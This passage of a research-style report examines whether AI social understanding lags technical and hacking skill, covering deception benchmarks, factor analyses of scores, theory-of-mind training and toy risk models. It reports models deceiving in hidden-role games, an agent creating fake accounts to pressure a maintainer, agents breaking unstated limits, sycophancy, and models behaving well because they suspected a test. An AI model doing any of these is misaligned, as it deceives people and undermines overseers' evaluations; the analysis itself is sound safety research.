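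No reliable trend line shows whether this has happened. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) says newer models have already made the results of NegotiationArena, a well-known 2024 test, outdated. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can also change with the choice of model and the test's settings, which makes it risky to combine separate studies into one trend.

### Cooperation and coordination

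*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, based largely on two classic games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. The survey describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that betrayed them at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and especially forgiving when betrayals were rare. Llama 3 behaved more like people and exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

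Cooperation in this game isn't necessarily a sign of social understanding. Developers train models to be agreeable, and an agreeable player will cooperate without thinking about its opponent.

In the other game, Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options, like a couple choosing between two concerts. People usually learn to take turns. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. When asked, it could predict that the other player would alternate, but it didn't act on the prediction. Prompting GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own significantly improved coordination, so part of the failure was in using social knowledge.

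The claim that size doesn't reliably help comes partly from EgoSocialArena, a set of social tests on which Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters performed about equally. All the models tested, including o1-preview, were at least 11% behind people. On GTBench, a collection of ten games, step-by-step reasoning didn't always help, but pretraining on computer code greatly improved strategic play, which suggests a direct link between technical and strategic skill. That link may not extend to social strategy, because several of the games, such as Connect-4, require little understanding of people.

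Although the survey dates from October 2026, the models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, which came out in September 2024. Most had no tools or additional reasoning. The findings are good evidence of a weakness in that period, but they can't show whether models have since caught up.

### Deception and hidden roles

To deceive someone, a model has to cause a false belief, so deception should improve with theory of mind. Early results fit this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a late version of GPT-3 failed to deceive even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 succeeded. False-belief scores on Kosinski's tasks also rose sharply between these two generations. In Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer among them, killers played by GPT-4 escaped more often than those played by smaller models. But it is unclear whether size, memorised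 examples or new training methods caused the improvement.

Newer models may deceive better than people do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares models with people in Mafia, a game where a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out, and its results suggest that the models deceived more effectively. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen (2025) also reports that AI outperformed people at deception.

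But such games don't isolate lying. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public statements made by 12 models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, a version of the same game. Wolves used more language expressing both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did. Language models acting as judges identified the speaker's role with 61% to 70% accuracy. But Cui, Yang and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true, and wolves know things that villagers don't, so the differences may come from the role rather than from dishonesty.

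In SocialGym, every model plays both sides. In Resistance, where spies try to get onto a team and sabotage its missions, GPT-5-mini was the best model at keeping spies out but only average as a spy, so skill at detecting deception evidently doesn't guarantee skill at deceiving. In Werewolves, 77% of GPT-5-mini's daytime votes as a villager were for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting and 16% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model.

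Even the better models were poor at keeping secrets. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and have to show that they know it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't, the chameleon. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but GPT-5-mini named it in 70% of the later discussions and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, after the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", a player announced that they all pointed to rugby. The models could take the chameleon's ignorance into account when choosing a clue, but usually not when explaining whom they suspected. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it didn't warn players that the chameleon would read the discussion.

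When a game's rules are simple, a model can also do well through a crude habit. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants may bribe the sheriff not to search their bags. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for those who didn't. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o took the bribes and searched those merchants' bags less often than other bags. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, searched 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and won this game, although it came last across all the games. It probably won through a habit of searching rather than a better understanding of smugglers.

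All the opponents in SocialGym were other models, and He et al. have no human results for comparison. A strategy that beats models may not work on people, who make different mistakes and may hold a grudge.

### Whether these skills follow technical or social scores

He and colleagues compared models' ratings in several kinds of game with their scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two tests of theory of mind, ToMBench and FANToM. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the models come in the same order on both measures and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

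| Games | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | *FANToM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles, such as Werewolves | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Simple matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Success in hidden-role games correlated with both kinds of score. The correlations with theory of mind were slightly higher, but the difference means little with only ten models. The models also ranged from very small ones to GPT-5-mini, and larger models tend to do better on all four tests. Performance in economic games did not correlate consistently with either kind of score. That result is less certain because it rests on two games, whose rankings were not very stable.

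Keeping secrets gave the clearest sign of a separate social skill. Models' success at it in Chameleon and in Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location, correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with their *FANToM* scores, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with their MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores. Both *FANToM* and secret-keeping require a model to track who knows what, which could explain the stronger correlations. The study by He and colleagues didn't include a coding or hacking test, so it can't show directly whether strategic skills rise with those technical skills.

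The strategic skills follow different patterns. Persuasion depends more on post-training than on model size and may need little insight into the listener. Performance in hidden-role games tracks general ability and theory of mind about equally, while bargaining performance depends heavily on the model's objective. Some models out-persuade champion debaters and negotiate as well as business students, which is hard to reconcile with a severe lag in social understanding. A moderate lag could easily go unnoticed, because a model can compensate by supplying many facts or using a good rule of thumb.

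An experiment with written advice also suggests that these skills are fairly separate. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten practice games against itself and write a strategy guide. A guide based on Werewolves raised the model's success rate as a werewolf from 37% to 67%. Guides based on other games, or on several games together, did not clearly improve results on average. If the games mainly tested one general ability to understand people, lessons from one should have helped more in the others.

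## Whether abilities rise together, and why they might not

If social understanding rises with other abilities, a forecaster can estimate it from coding scores, but if it depends on separate work, it may fall behind whenever developers focus elsewhere. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but very few of the benchmarks behind that finding test social understanding.

### One component behind many scores

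Researchers usually look for a shared pattern in scores with *principal component analysis*. Suppose a researcher plots each model as a dot, with its coding score on one axis and its maths score on the other. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal, and a model's position on that diagonal is nearly as informative as its two scores. The diagonal is the first component. The second component is at right angles to it and captures the remaining variation, such as being better at maths than at coding. With thirty benchmarks, the procedure is the same in thirty dimensions. Each component is a weighted sum of the scores, and the first uses the weights that make this sum vary most between models.

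The first component captures more of the variation when the benchmarks correlate more strongly. If k benchmarks on a common scale all correlate with one another at r, its share is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 unrelated benchmarks the share is 8%. If they all correlate at 0.79, it is 81%.

In the data behind its capability index, Epoch AI found that the first component captures about half the variance. The main benchmarks all have positive and fairly similar weights on it, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems. The weaker second component separates agentic work from mathematics and vision. It has positive weights for tests such as OSWorld, where a model operates a computer through its screen, and negative weights for the hardest FrontierMath problems and for questions about videos. Epoch AI calls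 this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

This second component is barely distinguishable from what random data of the same shape would produce. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

The common pattern is even stronger in complete data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs itself. Across 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with all twelve scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of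 the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

Abilities are correlated partly because newer models are better at almost everything. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the largest factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, but a large common factor remained. According to Zhu, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* removed the effect of model size instead, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So abilities seem to be correlated even among models of similar age or size.

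Two skills can be weakly related even when one component explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component captured 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. Yet HumanEval, a coding test in that set, correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test outside it. Some correlations in the study come from as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance. Still, a social test outside the usual set could also depart from the common pattern.

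Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that two abilities improve equally fast. If successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a coding test and 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% on a social test, the correlation is 1, although the coding score rises four times as fast. A common component can help predict whether social scores will rise when coding scores do, but estimating how much they will rise requires results from the social tests themselves.

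### How little of the data is social

The twelve benchmarks that account for most of the weight in Epoch AI's first component mainly cover science, mathematics, programming, games and puzzles. SimpleBench consists of trick questions about everyday situations, some of them social, but none of the twelve mainly tests theory of mind or intent inference.

Zhu's data include two tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. In an exploratory analysis with three factors, the tests of paid professional work clustered on one factor. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, had a loading of 1.01 on that factor, so its scores followed the factor very closely. GDPval, which covers tasks from many professions, had a loading of 0.84. The customer-service tests had loadings of only 0.54 and 0.50, as we would expect if dealing with customers were partly a separate skill.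 However, the interval for τ²-Bench's loading runs from 0.10 to 0.78, and the criterion Zhu chose in advance supported only one factor.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, provide only weak evidence of a separate social ability. They analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, one of which they labelled "social and ethical judgment". Its strongest loading is 0.38, for a test of recognising toxic comments, while several other factors have loadings above 0.8. The only other task listed with a strong positive loading is MMLU, the general knowledge exam, at 0.33. Their method also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so it couldn't have shown social judgement rising along with the other skills.

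An older study comes closer to measuring whether models give people what they want. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supposed safety benchmarks simply measure general capability. The researchers used the first principal component of scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks as a capability score for 26 chat models, then compared it with two measures of how much people like a model's answers. The rank correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations to approximate human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

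Ren and colleagues conclude that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on alignment. Judging by their correlations, models became better at satisfying people as they became more capable. But people may prefer an answer because its code works or its facts are right, so the correlations don't show that the models understood their users better.

### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

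Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. In one, which it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. A developer who improved that ability would improve everything, including social understanding, without working on each skill separately.

In the "contingent" world, improving one ability does not improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once. Social understanding, like every other ability, would then improve only as long as someone kept paying to improve it.

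There are precedents both for one ability rising alone and for many rising together. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned from general web text and still beat systems built for particular language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look about the same whether one underlying ability lifted all the others or developers improved each one separately. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data better evidence, since this would be less necessary if one ability lifted everything. But developers might spend heavily on this data even if training on it also improved many other abilities.

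To distinguish between the two views, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. SimpleToM is a rough approximation, because developers have little commercial reason to train models to predict, for example, whether Mary will buy mouldy crisps. GPT-5 predicted characters' behaviour about as well as GPT-4 did, despite more than two years of progress in coding, which favours the contingent view. But SimpleToM has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training, and one oddly worded test can't settle the matter. HiL-Bench scores rose quickly, which fits either view, because developers may have trained models to ask questions.

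Researchers could check this more systematically by applying Zhu's method to a theory-of-mind test. Zhu hides one benchmark, predicts its scores from the others and measures the error. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden professional benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had no advantage when Zhu used decision-tree methods to make the predictions. Poor predictions of theory-of-mind scores would suggest a separate ability, although they might also mean that the test was unreliable.

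### Lower levels and slower rates

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks to see whether the trend it had found in software tasks held elsewhere. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and coding ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Later estimates of the doubling time for software, at around four months, fall within that range. Horizons for using websites or operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

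A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is a little less than two years behind, which matches METR's estimate. If social understanding were like computer use, today's models could often misread people and still be on course to improve quickly.

Self-driving improved more slowly. Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR calculated this from drivers' records of how far the cars went before a person took over, which is a different method from the one used for the benchmarks. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's cars don't represent the best self-driving systems. Still, the result shows that progress in one area of AI can be several times slower than in another. In an older example, programs surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997 but not at Go until 2016.

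METR's comparison included no social domain. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. Computer use was the only area with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether weak skills usually catch up or stagnate. Part of the weakness in computer use may have had a simple technical cause. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, which better tools might fix. Failures to understand people probably have no equally simple fix.

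The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes social interaction in its comparison of AI with people. Its experts rate AI on nine abilities, from 1 for what AI mastered long ago to 5 for matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates systems as of November 2024 at 2 for both social interaction and problem solving, and at 3 for language.

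These ratings are a poor test of whether social skill lags. The OECD gave GPT-4o a 2 for social interaction partly because it has no body and no sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO also received a 2 because, although it has a body, it is worse at solving social problems. The upper levels for problem solving also require social reasoning, so that scale isn't purely technical. The OECD states that AI "lacks theory of mind", but o1-preview, released two months before the rating date, correctly answered 96% of the belief questions in MMToM-QA.

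Ratings from a single date can't give a rate of progress either. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* said the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems and that the project's researchers planned to revise the scales in early 2026. In May 2026, the OECD published a measure of how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations. By this measure, AI is furthest from jobs that require interpersonal understanding, judgement in context and complex decisions, and closest to routine office work. Because the OECD built the measure from the same indicators, it adds little independent evidence about social skill.

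### Answers that a program can check

The most common explanation for a widening gap is that technical work is easier to grade, which suits it to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This applies to hacking as well as programming, because an exploit either works or doesn't. METR similarly argues that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning.

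Progress in hacking and software sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out, which is consistent with the idea that training on automatically marked answers favours technical skills. This kind of training also brought large gains in maths and code but mixed results on belief tests. But a program can mark a belief-test question, such as where Maxi will look, as easily as a maths problem, so developers could train theory of mind in the same way if automatic marking were all that mattered.

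Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions (HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM). The models improved on questions like those in the training sets, but the skill didn't transfer to other kinds of theory-of-mind test. With prolonged training, the models learned to exploit statistical patterns in the questions, and their scores on unfamiliar tests stagnated or fell.

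A later study, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem lay in the questions. The researchers asked a language model to look for simple rules that would answer theory-of-mind questions without reasoning about minds. They also looked for wording that gave away the right answer. Four of the eight datasets had serious shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. On HiToM, for instance, the answer was nearly always where the object had been when the first person named in the question left the scene. Following that rule scored 95%, even though it ignores everyone else's beliefs.

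This figure is hard to reconcile with the contradictory answer keys that You and colleagues found in HiToM, which should keep any consistent answering rule from scoring 89% or higher. The two groups may have used different subsets of the questions. *FANToM* was also among the four datasets with shortcuts, so its rising scores may partly reflect models learning to exploit them.

Training on flawed questions can lower a model's score on other tests. Zhong and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, which raised its ExploreToM score from 62% to about 95% but lowered its HiToM score from 43.6% to around 35%. This happened with both reinforcement learning and *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. HiToM is a poor measure because it also has shortcuts, but the drop suggests that the model had learned something specific to ExploreToM.

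The researchers then trained the same model on OpenToM, a set of story questions in which they had found no shortcuts. They rewarded the model for correct answers in the required format. One group of questions is about attitudes, such as how a character feels about what someone else did.

| Training | All questions | Attitude questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 65% |
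| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 76% |

Reinforcement learning worked best when the model reasoned before answering, and Zhong and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to datasets it hadn't trained on. So the earlier failure doesn't show that theory of mind can't be trained. But supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement by itself. For this small model, good questions mattered more than the choice of training method.

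The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning also varied with the material. It was 6 percentage points for stories and about 7 for tests that included video, but only 2 for conversations, which most resemble an assistant's work. And as SimpleToM showed, even a model that answers every question correctly may not apply that knowledge.

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains behaviour more directly, through simulated social encounters such as negotiation and collaboration. A single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which remarks helped or hurt, so the method rewards each remark separately on several dimensions. It achieved the best results at the time for reaching social goals in the Sotopia environment, scoring 7.17 on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set. However, a trained model assigns the rewards, so the results are only as trustworthy as its scoring. A character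 can also reach its goal by being pushy or lucky, without understanding the other person.

These experiments and the work on clarifying questions, persuasion and negotiation show that developers can train many social skills against an automatic score. But it is hard to build a score that rewards understanding people and that a model can't earn more easily some other way. Programming has the same problem, as reward hacking shows, but a program's tests at least check something the customer needs.

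### What developers invest in

Coding may also improve faster because developers spend more on it. Epoch AI offers suggestive evidence for this. The strengths of Claude models match Anthropic's known priorities, and developers are buying specialised training environments for particular industries. Models would also get better at hacking, even if no developer set out to improve it, because hacking draws heavily on programming.

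A model's strengths don't reliably show how its developer spent money, though, because the same money may buy more progress in coding than in social skill. Customers also pay for assistants that understand them. The leaderboard Zhu studied includes both coding and customer-service tests, and Zhu notes that its rankings influence what organisations buy. A company that loses contracts because its model mishandles customers has a reason to fix the problem.

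Commercial pressure probably improves some kinds of social understanding more than others. A customer notices when an assistant misses the point and may switch to a competitor. But if an assistant misreads an online shop owner's request and writes a payment module that charges people twice, she may not find out for weeks, and she may never connect the problem to the misreading. If developers respond mainly to complaints, models should improve fastest at meeting the needs users know they have.

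### Who decides the right answer

Training or testing social understanding requires someone to decide what a person believed or meant, and these judgements can be expensive and open to dispute. Collin's greeting to Nina in *FANToM* had at least two defensible interpretations, but the official answer accepted only one. The OECD counted thousands of tests for language but found relatively few benchmarks that address the full complexity of social interaction.

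A program can generate almost unlimited stories with known answers, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that machine-written questions were especially prone to shortcuts when they only required tracking where things were and who had seen them. Questions about intentions were much less prone to shortcuts. Models therefore tend to learn less about people from the material that is easiest to produce in bulk.

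Ordinary use provides another source of labels. When a user interrupts an agent or pushes back, as often happened in the *SWE-chat* sessions, the correction suggests that the agent may have misunderstood. Developers with millions of users could collect many such corrections. But these labels are noisy, and they are missing when the user is mistaken and never notices.

### Rewards for agreeable answers

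Reinforcement learning from human feedback could even work against social understanding. If the people who compare answers prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them. It then helps people act on mistaken beliefs that it should have corrected.

Maimon and colleagues found signs of such a bias in Chatbot Arena. Across the 13 models they could compare, votes tracked general language skill and confident factual recall, but only weakly tracked precision and advanced reasoning. Models that were good at formal inference and avoiding bias tended to do worse in the votes, perhaps because their answers seemed cautious or rigid. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warm made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

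But flattery takes some social understanding, because a model has to work out what someone wants to hear. Rewarding agreeable answers might therefore improve its ability to infer mental states while making it less likely to act in the user's interest. Tests that only measure how well a model infers a person's beliefs would miss that harm.

Agreeableness also can't explain most of agents' failures. On TiGanEval, only a tenth of the failures that Liu and colleagues examined came mainly from going along with the user's mistaken belief. Agents more often overrode a rule documented in the project, which doesn't suggest excessive deference.

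## What an uneven profile implies for risk forecasts

A lag in social understanding would make some harms from AI more likely and others less likely. Its effect on a risk forecast therefore depends on how the harm comes about.

### Three routes to harm

In *misuse*, a person uses a model to do harm. The person supplies the intention, so the model needs only technical skill. The 2025 espionage campaign is an example.

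In an *accident*, nobody wants the harm. A model misunderstands what people want and competently does the wrong thing. The payment module that charges the shop's customers twice is one example, and an agent that wipes the wrong live database would be a worse one.

In *manipulation by the system*, a model misleads people in pursuit of something its training has led it to seek. That takes technical skill, an understanding of the people it deceives, and a motive. The motive can be as mundane as finishing a hacking test, which is what Claude Mythos 5 was trying to do when it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

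Some cases do not fit these categories neatly. A fraudster who uses a model to win victims' trust is misusing the model's social skill. A model that understands people better might also refuse to help attackers who lie to it, as those in the espionage campaign did.

### A toy model

The following model ignores those complications and uses invented numbers, so it is only an illustration. Let T be the chance that an AI system succeeds at a technically demanding action, and U the chance that it correctly reads the people involved. If the two are independent, then

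misuse risk = T

accident risk = T × (1 − U)

manipulation risk = T × U

The manipulation formula applies to a system that already has a motive to manipulate.

| | Starting point | Only technical skill improves | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill, T | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Social understanding, U | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Misuse risk | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accident risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
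| Manipulation risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If technical capabilities improve while social understanding stays the same, the risks of accidents, manipulation and misuse all double. If social understanding improves too, misuse risk still doubles, manipulation risk more than triples, and accidents become a little rarer than they were at the start.

Social understanding can improve somewhat more slowly than technical skill without making accidents more likely. If technical skill (T) doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of a misreading has to halve to keep accident risk at 0.2, so social understanding (U) has to rise from 0.5 to 0.75. In log-odds, U gains 1.10 while T gains 1.79. Other starting values give a different ratio, so a forecaster needs to know how often models misread people now as well as how fast they are improving.

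The number of accidents also depends on how much work people give to models, and they give them more as the models improve. If the number of tasks rose tenfold while the risk per task fell from 0.2 to 0.16, there would be eight times as many accidents.

The toy model also assumes that a system always acts on what it understands. If it does so only three quarters of the time, and both abilities are at 0.8, the risk of unwanted harm is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.32, twice the accident risk in the table. The SimpleToM results and the attacks by Mythos 5 suggest that this gap between understanding and action can be large.

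Whether better social understanding is good news overall depends on two more quantities. Let M be the chance that a system has a motive to manipulate, and S the cost of a successful manipulation relative to an accident:

expected harm = T × (1 − U) + T × U × M × S

Better social understanding reduces this total if M × S is below 1 and increases it if M × S is above 1. If one system in a hundred had such a motive, a manipulation would have to be 100 times as harmful as an accident for the total to stay the same. Two people who agree about the trend can therefore disagree about whether to welcome it, if one worries mainly about botched payments and the other about an AI seizing power.

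This quantifies the common view that social understanding helps with both alignment and deception. It also shows why motives matter more as models improve. In the table, giving a system a motive to manipulate adds 0.2 to the risk at the start and 0.64 once both abilities have risen.

### The "Golem Problem"

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, use the name "Golem Problem" for a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but without the common sense to operate safely. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that carries out its orders literally. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at grasping context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues think this combination could increase both accidents and misuse.

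The AM-Bench agents, which completed tasks while breaking limits that their instructions had left out, fit this description.

However, Morris and colleagues also suggest that a highly uneven system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an evenly capable one. It may lack the breadth to carry out complicated plans by itself, so it still needs people to fill the gaps, and those people can monitor it.

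Weak social understanding makes a model less capable of attacks that depend on persuading people, but it offers little protection against purely technical ones. A model that misreads people would struggle to recruit an accomplice or talk an employee into revealing a password. It would have less trouble with a plan that involves only machines. GPT-6 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network without human help, although the network had no defenders.

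People also have to notice the weakness before they can compensate for it. Morris and colleagues also warn that users who see a system's impressive strengths may overestimate its weakest abilities and trust it too much. In that case, unevenness would lead to less supervision. This could easily happen with agents like those in AM-Bench, whose completion rates looked almost normal.

They advise forecasters to track a model's general level of ability, or "floor", as well as its peaks. Planning a biological attack or exploiting a security flaw requires a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, so a rising floor makes such plans more feasible, and it also makes new peaks more likely. By this argument, progress in social understanding could be a warning sign even if it reduced accidents. But the abilities in their examples are mostly technical, so the case for watching social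 tests is weaker than the case for watching general ones.

Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last, but they acknowledge that it could be temporary. A sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. The main danger would then shift from accidents to manipulation, and years of experience with clumsy agents that take instructions too literally would prepare people poorly for it.

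The available data do not yet establish how unevenness relates to harm. Morris and colleagues call for research on this question, and so far the only support for their own index is a two-task example.

### Building systems that don't model people

If understanding people makes a system better at deceiving them, developers could try to build capable systems that understand people as little as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that safety researchers should put more effort into this approach. Their term "human model" means a system's representation of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think.

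Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI can model what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and people inspect the plan before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that looks good to inspectors but works badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

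AISI's investigation offers some evidence for this concern, since newer Anthropic models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. Recognising a test is different from understanding the people who set it, but it undermines the evaluation in the same way.

Their other main argument is that developers may design a safe system correctly in theory and still make a programming error when building it. A faulty system that only solves puzzles will probably fail harmlessly, but one with a detailed model of human preferences could do much worse. For example, a flipped plus or minus sign could make it pursue the opposite of what people want. It would also be better at finding the mistakes its supervisors are likely to make. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn one into the other.

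They also list serious difficulties with their proposal. Written specifications almost always leave out something people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without a model of people. In the shop owner's case, an agent with no idea what shopkeepers want would have no reason to look for double charges unless someone told it to. Even apparently neutral tasks contain clues about the people who set them, and a system may do some work better if it models people.

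Another objection is that a system that people closely monitor and correct will tend to learn about those people, so keeping it ignorant of them could mean giving up much of the oversight that was supposed to keep it safe.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should build systems that model people very well or not at all. The toy model gives the same result because expected harm is linear in U, so it is always lowest at one end of the range. When M × S is above 1, the best value of U is zero, but then every successful action counts as an accident. Setting U to zero makes sense only if people first turn each job into a task that requires no understanding of anyone, which is feasible for checking a mathematical proof but much less so for running a shop.

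Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on text and video that people produced, but language models learn largely from human text. A language model whose social understanding lags still has a partial model of people, so it offers little of the protection they hoped to get from AI that doesn't model people. Their argument is more relevant to specialised systems and to decisions about what to train next.

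### What a single index hides

Forecasters often summarise a model with one number. The table applies the toy model to three imaginary systems with the same average ability.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill, T | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Social understanding, U | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misuse risk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accident risk | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
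| Manipulation risk | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

System A is six times as likely as system C to cause an accident and twice as dangerous in the hands of a criminal. A forecaster needs separate social and technical scores to tell them apart, because the two systems have the same average and are equally uneven in opposite directions.

Another problem is that real indexes contain few social tests. A rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index is good evidence of growing technical skill, so it helps forecast misuse. But it can't show whether accident risk is rising or falling, because that depends on how many misreadings remain.

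A single index is enough for some questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the index to describe how AI might speed up its own development. AI with a higher index can do more research work, which increases total research effort and raises the index further. He thinks recent evidence has greatly strengthened the case that a higher index means more research work. It is less certain that more work will increase total effort, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Technical skill probably matters most in this loop, so leaving out social understanding may do little harm. But the result only forecasts how fast technical ability will grow, and using it to forecast accidents requires information that the index doesn't include.

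### Extending a trend

Even within hacking, where the data are best, small differences in the trend lead to very different forecasts. Over 24 months, a doubling time of 8 months gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives just over five, or about 34-fold growth. AISI produced both estimates within three months of each other. Leaving one model out of the later estimate gives growth of between 28-fold and 58-fold, depending on which model is left out.

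Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, the slower trend would reach about two hours by September 2027 and the faster one about nine. Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more in the spring of 2026, so even the faster forecast was apparently too slow by more than a year. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

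Harm depends on how well targets are defended, how many people want to attack them and how quickly defenders fix their software, so a 34-fold increase in task length doesn't mean 34 times as much harm.

Social scores are even harder to extrapolate. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on *FANToM*. If scores kept rising at that test's past rate, they would reach about 93% after two years, leaving a 7% failure rate. At the slower rate seen on *CogToM*, they would reach about 87%, leaving a 13% failure rate. The higher failure rate would roughly double accident risk in the toy model. An improvement as sudden as the one on Kosinski's tasks would bring the failure rate close to zero.

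These figures all measure belief tracking in written conversations. TiGanEval is the most relevant test for accidents like the shop's, but it has results from only one point in time. A forecaster who uses the hacking trend instead assumes that the two abilities rise together.

### Which abilities have safety thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

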